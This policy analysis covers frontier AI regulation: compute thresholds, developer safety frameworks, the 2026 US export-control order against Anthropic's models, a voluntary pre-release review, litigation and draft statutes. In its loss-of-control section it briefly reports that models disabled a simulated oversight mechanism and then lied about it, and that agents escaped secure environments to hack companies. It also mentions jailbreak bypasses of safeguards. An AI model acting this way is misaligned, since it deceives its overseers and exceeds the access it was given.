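# Policy levers for managing frontier AI risk: national law, international agreements, courts and public safety science

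## The risks and the tools governments have

Frontier AI policy consists of the rules governments make for companies building the most capable AI systems and the ways officials check that those companies comply. The field is young. The first international summit on it met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force only in 2024. Much of the difficulty is that the technology changes month by month, while most government tools take years to put in place.

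### Frontier models and how to measure them

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code or analysing data. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, images and other data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model useful, largely by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

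A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. The report is a scientific review by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The definition is sensible but hard to use in law, because a company needs to know whether a law applies to it before it trains a model, and the capability needed to qualify changes every few months. Legislators have therefore mostly used a proxy, the amount of computation used in training.

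Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The total can be estimated from the model or from the hardware. Each token of training data, a word or a piece of one, takes about two operations per weight to process and about four more to work out how the weights should change. The total is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the hardware estimate, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations if they run for 90 days at 40% of full speed. An official with access to both sets of records can check one estimate against the other. As enacted,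 the AI Act presumes that a model needs its strictest treatment above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶.

Training compute has become a worse proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues point out that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and the second of these adds nothing to the training total. Small models can also gain capability through distillation, in which they learn from the outputs of a larger model; some researchers have managed this with as few as 1,000 examples. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors come largely from Chinese companies and universities, uses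 no compute threshold. It defines the frontier by capability and adds that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions a model has. That definition works for a report, but a statute still needs either a number or an official with the power to decide which models count.

### Evaluations and safety frameworks

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for inputs that make the model misbehave. An uplift study compares how well two groups do at a task, one with the model and one with only the internet. Because a realistic rehearsal of weapon-making could break national law or a treaty, researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A low score can mean that the model is harmless or that the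 testers missed something, and this ambiguity becomes a serious problem once legal duties depend on the result.

A safety framework is a developer's written account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one, and twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025. The core is usually an if-then commitment, in which the developer applies a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of ability. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI's ability to improve itself. It required safeguards and security controls at a "High" rating and would halt development at a "Critical" rating until those controls met a stricter standard. Meta would not release a model in its "High" tier and would stop developing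 one in its "Critical" tier. Anthropic ranked models by AI Safety Level and had not yet defined level 4 or above.

These promises have had some effect. In 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under the stricter level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. But each developer sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance, and found that the frameworks typically do not quantify the risk a company will accept, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power.

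### What the rules are meant to prevent

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud and fake imagery, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks arise from very wide use and include job losses and people becoming less able to think and decide for themselves. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Rules for frontier developers mostly address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

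Much of the science behind biological and chemical weapons has long been available online. Novices usually lack the practical skill to use it, but models have started to help with this. In one study, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Uplift studies, which measure how much access to a model improves people's performance, have had more mixed results. Early ones found little or no effect, but they used small samples and models that are now obsolete. A later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial assistance on tasks that stood in for weapons work. Novices still need equipment and controlled materials, and must carry out delicate physical procedures. Experts disagree about how much protection these obstacles give.

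The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same capability to find and patch vulnerabilities first, so it remains unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. The US government has acted despite this uncertainty. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a US directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities.

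Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions. The system must have the abilities to undermine control, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans; it must tend to use them that way; and people must have deployed it with enough access to do damage. The tendency can arise without malice from anyone. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal, one that still fitted its training. In other experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about it.

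Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) have since reported in *AISN #79* that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These incidents fall well short of an irrecoverable loss of control, but they show that the underlying behaviour can cause harm outside the laboratory.

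### How bad could it be?

Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI systems. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think catastrophe is implausible, either because they believe AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The best-known statement of the sceptical position is the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to be transformative, like electricity or the internet, but over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however fast the models improve. That gives existing institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences of likely targets, for instance through better software security, than try to confine powerful models to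 a few trusted companies, which they think would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* therefore include sceptics, since Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan a senior adviser. The weak point of their argument is that attackers can use new models without waiting for slow institutions to adopt them.

Official bodies tend to take a middle position. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the report also says there is no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, but that does not establish how likely a loss of control is. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so the two assessments are less independent than they look. The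 World Internet Conference considers crime, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns, and treats catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood.

Better evidence would help with the part of this disagreement that concerns what models can do now and how people deploy them, but no current test will settle the part about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather more evidence, so measurement is one of the few policies that both sides can support.

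### Why companies may do too little

The economic case for intervention is that companies' own reasons to avoid disasters are too weak, because much of the harm would fall on people who neither make nor buy the product. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer C in lost sales and cut the expected harm from its model by H. The public gains from the test whenever H is larger than C. The developer, however, bears only a fraction s of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it gains only when s × H is larger than C. If H is $500 million, C is $100 million and s is one tenth, the test would save the developer only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to run the test. Bengio and colleagues observe that harms from AI can be diffuse, delayed and hard to trace to a source, which keeps s small. Bankruptcy lowers s further in the worst cases, since no company can pay for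 more damage than it is worth.

Competition raises C, because a month's delay does a company little harm if every rival waits too, but may lose it the market if none of them do. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by six weeks and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. A company that fears being overtaken has good reason to want such a rule for everybody, and so does a company that is already ahead. Governments are similarly reluctant to slow their own developers while other countries press on.

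Developers also know things about their models that outsiders do not, such as what data they used, which safety problems came up and how the models scored on internal tests. They often have more capable systems in house than the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Most countries cannot evaluate frontier models themselves and depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, eWeek's summary of the UN panel's findings.

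None of this shows that any particular intervention is worthwhile. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Broad limits on models that can find software flaws would also take those models away from defenders. These problems seem a better argument for rules that are easy to revise than for no rules.

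### Five levers

An order under existing powers is the quickest tool. A president, minister or agency can act within days by using authority the legislature has already granted, for example over exports or national security. The order can restrict access to a model or delay its release, but only as far as the existing statute allows, and it binds only those it names. Often a request is enough. Hiscott and colleagues note that OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. The general release followed on July 9, 2026. Speed matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights for download, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

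A statute usually takes a legislature years to draft, negotiate and bring into effect. It binds every developer that fits its definitions, including rivals, so it is the natural answer to a race between developers within one country. It can require evaluations, published safety frameworks, and incident reports to the authorities when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. It can also attach penalties and create new powers for use with the other levers.

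An injured person, or a public official such as a state attorney general, can sue under existing law for damages or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Courts can grant emergency injunctions within days, but a final judgment often takes years, and damages come only after the harm. A judgment binds only the parties, although a precedent shows other developers that they could be held liable too. Liability therefore raises s, as defined above, but how much is uncertain, because claimants may struggle to trace an injury to one design choice when the model's developer, the builder of the application and the user all contributed to it.

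A treaty is an agreement between states, and typically the slowest of the five levers. It binds the governments that join, which must then bind their own companies. It can set common limits, require states to share information and provide for inspections. No other lever can restrain developers in rival countries together, though only a few countries may matter most, since the United States and China produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024. A treaty also depends on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are complying. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found verification and compliance among their weaker areas.

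Legislatures can fund safety science without imposing obligations on anyone. Agencies spend the money on government testing offices, such as CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom, or on grants to outside researchers. Funding can arrive within months, but reliable methods may take years to develop. The other levers depend on this work because an official who orders a delay, or a judge who asks whether a developer took reasonable care, needs a way to tell how dangerous the model is without relying on the developer's word.

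| Lever | Who acts | How fast | Whom it binds | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under existing powers | President, minister or agency | Days to months | The companies it names | Restricted access, a delayed release, export limits, within the bounds of older law |
| Statute | Legislature | Usually years | Every developer that fits the definition | Evaluations, safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties |
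| Lawsuit | Injured person or public official, then a court | Days for an emergency injunction, often years for a judgment | The parties; others indirectly, through precedent | Damages, or an injunction to act or to stop |
| Treaty | National governments | Usually years | States that join, and companies through national law | Common limits, information sharing, inspections |
| Public funding of safety science | Legislature, then agencies and researchers | Months for money, years for dependable methods | Nobody, apart from conditions on grants | Nothing directly; it supplies the tests and expertise that the other levers need |

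## Acting under existing powers: orders and voluntary testing

A government that wants to restrain a frontier developer this month has to use laws that its legislature passed for other purposes. In the United States, export controls cover technology with military uses, procurement law lets agencies decide whom they buy from, and the Defense Production Act lets the president direct private companies to supply what national security requires. Officials can also ask a developer to act voluntarily. During 2026 the Trump administration used export controls and procurement law against Anthropic and threatened it with the Defense Production Act. It also asked OpenAI to slow a launch, and OpenAI did.

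### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 was for selected organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Fable 5 offered similar capabilities to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for attacks.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries the account by Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter. The ban applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice,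 so it switched both models off for everybody.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Two days later, a group of House members wrote to the department that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued.

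Lutnick then began to ease the controls. A June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Roughly 100 organisations got the model back. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

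### Is using a model an export?

Export lawyers call a letter like Lutnick's an "is-informed" letter. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the bureau usually tells a maker of chips or chip-making equipment that it needs a licence to sell to particular Chinese customers, and often follows with a public rule. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

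Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A regulation allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulation is a poor basis for a ban that reached every country. The statute is broader, but it still concerns exports, and it is far from obvious that letting a person type a question into Fable 5 counts as an export.

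*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines whether using the model remotely counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

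The Commerce Department's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology itself. Anthropic has complained about this. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs.

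The department's case looks weak for access over the internet and much stronger for the weights, which are the technology itself. A company that offers a model only through its own servers would therefore have some chance of winning a challenge to the next letter. Emergency sanctions powers would not be an easy substitute, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials". Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion LegalTech sued, before a court could settle these questions.

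### The reason for the order

Lutnick gave no explanation, so outsiders have had to piece one together. According to Axios, the administration says that Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) and that Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a grave failure in which researchers gained access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

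Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It also said that the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. It conceded that every model on the market has narrow bypasses and that somebody would probably find a broad one eventually.

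Anthropic had a commercial incentive to play the problem down, but the government published nothing that readers could compare with the company's account. They therefore cannot tell whether the June finding was a routine defect or an emergency. Evaluators could find out by trying the reported bypass on Fable 5 and its competitors and comparing what each model then does.

The process inside government was short. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026) that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they need not sign off on an is-informed letter. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the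 risks. When asked whether the bureau had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI, the testing office elsewhere in the Commerce Department. CAISI may well have done careful work, but nobody outside government can check it.

It is just as hard to say what changed before the withdrawal. By June 26 Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. By June 30 it had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). These promises about conduct do not show whether the safeguards were stronger on July 1 than on June 12.

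The secrecy encouraged speculation, noted by Just Security, that the government was targeting Anthropic, which had been in open conflict with the Defense Department since February. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and gains little from hurting it. The government also wanted OpenAI to restrict a launch that same month, so its worry about cyber capabilities extended beyond one firm. Mayer Brown had doubts about the law but thought the risk of foreign military-intelligence use had a factual basis in the public record. Perhaps officials had a real security concern and handled it more harshly because relations were already bad. The public evidence is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

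### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a much gentler procedure. It gave agencies 60 days to build classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before showing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

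The 30 days were a compromise. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* recounts that the White House had called off a May 21 signing ceremony because of worries about American competitiveness. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even with the shorter period, the order was a change of direction, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release.

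Testers cannot block a model's release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that a developer may release a model before testing is finished, or never submit it. Trump's order also states that nothing in the testing section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Lutnick's demand for a licence did not formally contradict this, because the disclaimer covers only that section and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Still, a developer who read the order on June 11 could reasonably have expected not to need a licence.

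The restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a trial of the approach before the framework existed. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer, whose launch matches OpenAI's, that announced on June 26 that it had previewed its new models to the government and told officials which partners would get them first. The developer called this a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process. The wait for general release lasted about two weeks and involved no order or lawsuit. OpenAI was still unhappy with the arrangement and, according to Axios, told the government that such reviews were not sustainable.

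The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework itself private, although it is not classified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Constantin adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews.

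There is a decent case for voluntary testing. It can start without Congress, and officials can revise it as the tests improve. The NSA knows things about real attacks that no company could put in a benchmark, and publishing the questions would let developers train for them. Infrastructure operators get time to fix their systems before attackers have the same model. Companies also have a reason to take part, since government testing may reassure banks, hospitals and defence contractors that are deciding whether to buy their models.

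None of this requires secret terms. The White House could keep the test questions classified and still publish who may apply, how long a review takes, and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. A company that has read the framework can book testing time and plan its launch around it, while a smaller one may discover the requirements a week before release. Companies that take part in the discussions can also press for rules that match what they already do. Developers who publish their weights have a further problem, because a procedure built around a short list of trusted partners suits products whose makers can grant access one customer at a time.

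The framework also does little about biological weapons or loss of control, because its benchmarks measure cyber capabilities. And because the scheme is voluntary, its success depends on the least cooperative developer. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway. The scheme is therefore less voluntary than it looks, and the government's power to enforce it depends on the same disputed claim that access to a model is an export.

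### The Pentagon's blacklist in court

A dispute earlier in the year shows how American courts respond when officials stretch an existing power. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop those too. If it refused, he warned, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions.

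When the deadline came, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3, under a 2010 statute on the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no notice or chance to respond. She also found that the designation fell outside the statute and was arbitrary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the ban on contractors.

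The most useful part of the ruling for AI policy is its discussion of the evidence. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after both public announcements, in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government did not rebut this evidence, and its lawyers then backed away from the claim. Lin observed that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. A hearing would have corrected the government's technical mistake as well as protecting the company.

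The ruling left the department free to buy from another supplier, as MeriTalk notes, but critics still think it went too far. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to choose another supplier, but not a good one for forbidding a contractor's accounting department from using Claude.

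The department had made a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on September 25, with one of three judges dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial loss against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises both decisions. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because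 it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

Two courts have reached opposite results on much the same conduct, under different statutes and with different degrees of deference, so a developer cannot count on either result. Export orders are even harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which challengers usually rely on to ask a court to set aside an arbitrary agency decision. They have to argue instead that the order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute. Lin took six months to reach a final judgment, while the June order lasted 18 days.

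### When an order is worth using

Speed is the strongest argument for orders. Lutnick acted three days after the release, and the models were offline within hours of his order. If the safeguards on a widely used model really had failed, a bill still in committee or a lawsuit would have been too slow to help. An order also reaches users in every country where the developer sells, and an official can withdraw it quickly if it turns out to be a mistake.

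However, the order about foreigners also took the models away from Americans and from allied organisations that were using them for cyber defence. Other developers learned very little from it because Lutnick published no standard they could test their models against. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass is enough to justify a recall, the same rule would halt nearly every new release in the industry. That argument is self-interested, but without a published threshold nobody can show that it is wrong. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the bureau was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

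Some of these problems can be fixed under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control covering any model that has them. An official could also attach written reasons and an expiry date to an emergency order, name the test result that prompted it, and give the developer a few days to reply. Those steps would have taken the Commerce Department little effort in June. Only a court or Congress, however, can settle whether access is an export. Anthropic itself says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, and a Senate proposal would create such a power.

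## Writing a frontier AI statute

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to stretch export law in June to get two models off the market. A statute can give an official that power explicitly, set conditions on its use, and define developers' obligations in advance. Its drafters must decide which companies it covers, what those companies must do and report, what the penalties are for violations, and whether the state may stop a release.

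California's legislature has passed two bills to regulate frontier AI. The first, SB 1047 in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He thought it was too broad and poorly matched to actual risk, according to a summary by CCIA, an industry association (*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, 2025). Newsom then asked a group of experts for principles for frontier AI policy, and they proposed "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which draws on their work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. Technology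 industry lobbying still weakened it, according to Winshell (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025).

New York and Illinois followed the same pattern. New York's RAISE Act originally barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed that ban and brought the text close to California's. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. In July they followed it with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925).

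### Whom to cover

All these American texts define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of that, above which a model is presumed to belong in the strict class of models with "systemic risk". A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not belong in that class. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class because of its capabilities or number of users.

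China's rules set no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The measures do not cover a model that a company uses only in house, however capable it is.

American drafters add a second test for company size, since a firm with one big model and few customers cannot handle as much paperwork as Google. SB 53 defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but they need not publish a safety framework.

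Revenue is an odd measure of danger. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model as capable as anyone's, but it would stay in California's lower tier if it sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act therefore also counts what a company spends on developing AI. A large developer is one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of such spending over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending. Because a company must meet both tests, the laboratory with no sales would fall outside both categories. The revenue test seems to add little, since spending $1 billion on AI already identifies a serious developer.

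The timing of the threshold tests also matters. A company that passes $500 million in February keeps its lighter duties under Californian law until the following January. The FRONTIER Act recalculates both sums on the first of every month and gives companies 90 days to comply.

Drafters also have to specify who is responsible for a model that somebody else has modified. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run. This sensibly covers post-training, but leaves it unclear whether a company that lightly adjusts another firm's 10²⁶-operation model takes on the duties of a frontier developer.

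### What to require

The central duty in the American texts is to publish a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the framework must cover the developer's risk thresholds and how the developer tests against them, protects the weights from theft, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on this duty across state and international rules, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that include it.

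California lets each developer choose what goes in its framework, and fines large developers that break their own. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal one, but it also rewards companies for promising little or vaguely. The FRONTIER Act would address this by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for every framework. The Under Secretary would review those requirements each year.

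Illinois requires an independent audit of large developers, and the FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of check. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither could hold a financial interest in the other, payment could not depend on the result, and the developer would have to publish a redacted report within 30 days. Because a company with a weak framework could still pass this audit, very large developers would also need a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their frameworks were adequate and report at least every six months.

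The bill's test for "adequate" is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that promised benefits worth $100 billion and carried a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion would pass easily, because the expected loss is $10 billion. But the people who would suffer the disaster are not necessarily the ones who would get the benefits, and much of the evidence about benefits would presumably come from the developer.

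The AI Act requires more than disclosure. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the model and report serious incidents. A developer that published an honest account of an unsafe model could satisfy most of SB 53 and still violate the AI Act. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains these duties in more detail. Its signatories write a framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the market, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

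China's assessment is more like an exam, with a national standard that calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, and commercial and personal rights. The assessment is a demanding check on what a chatbot tells the public but a weak check on risks from weapons or loss of control.

### What to report, and how fast

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Obernolte and Trahan proposed 15 days in their June draft and shortened it to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. If death or serious injury is imminent, both California and the FRONTIER Act require a report within 24 hours. The EU's Code sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health, property or the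 environment.

Engineers rarely understand an incident within three days, so a longer deadline produces better reports and fewer false alarms. But other companies may have the same flaw, and they need a warning before the full explanation is ready. The FRONTIER Act handles this tradeoff reasonably well. Its 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so the developer cannot wait to finish its own inquiry, but it can amend the report afterwards.

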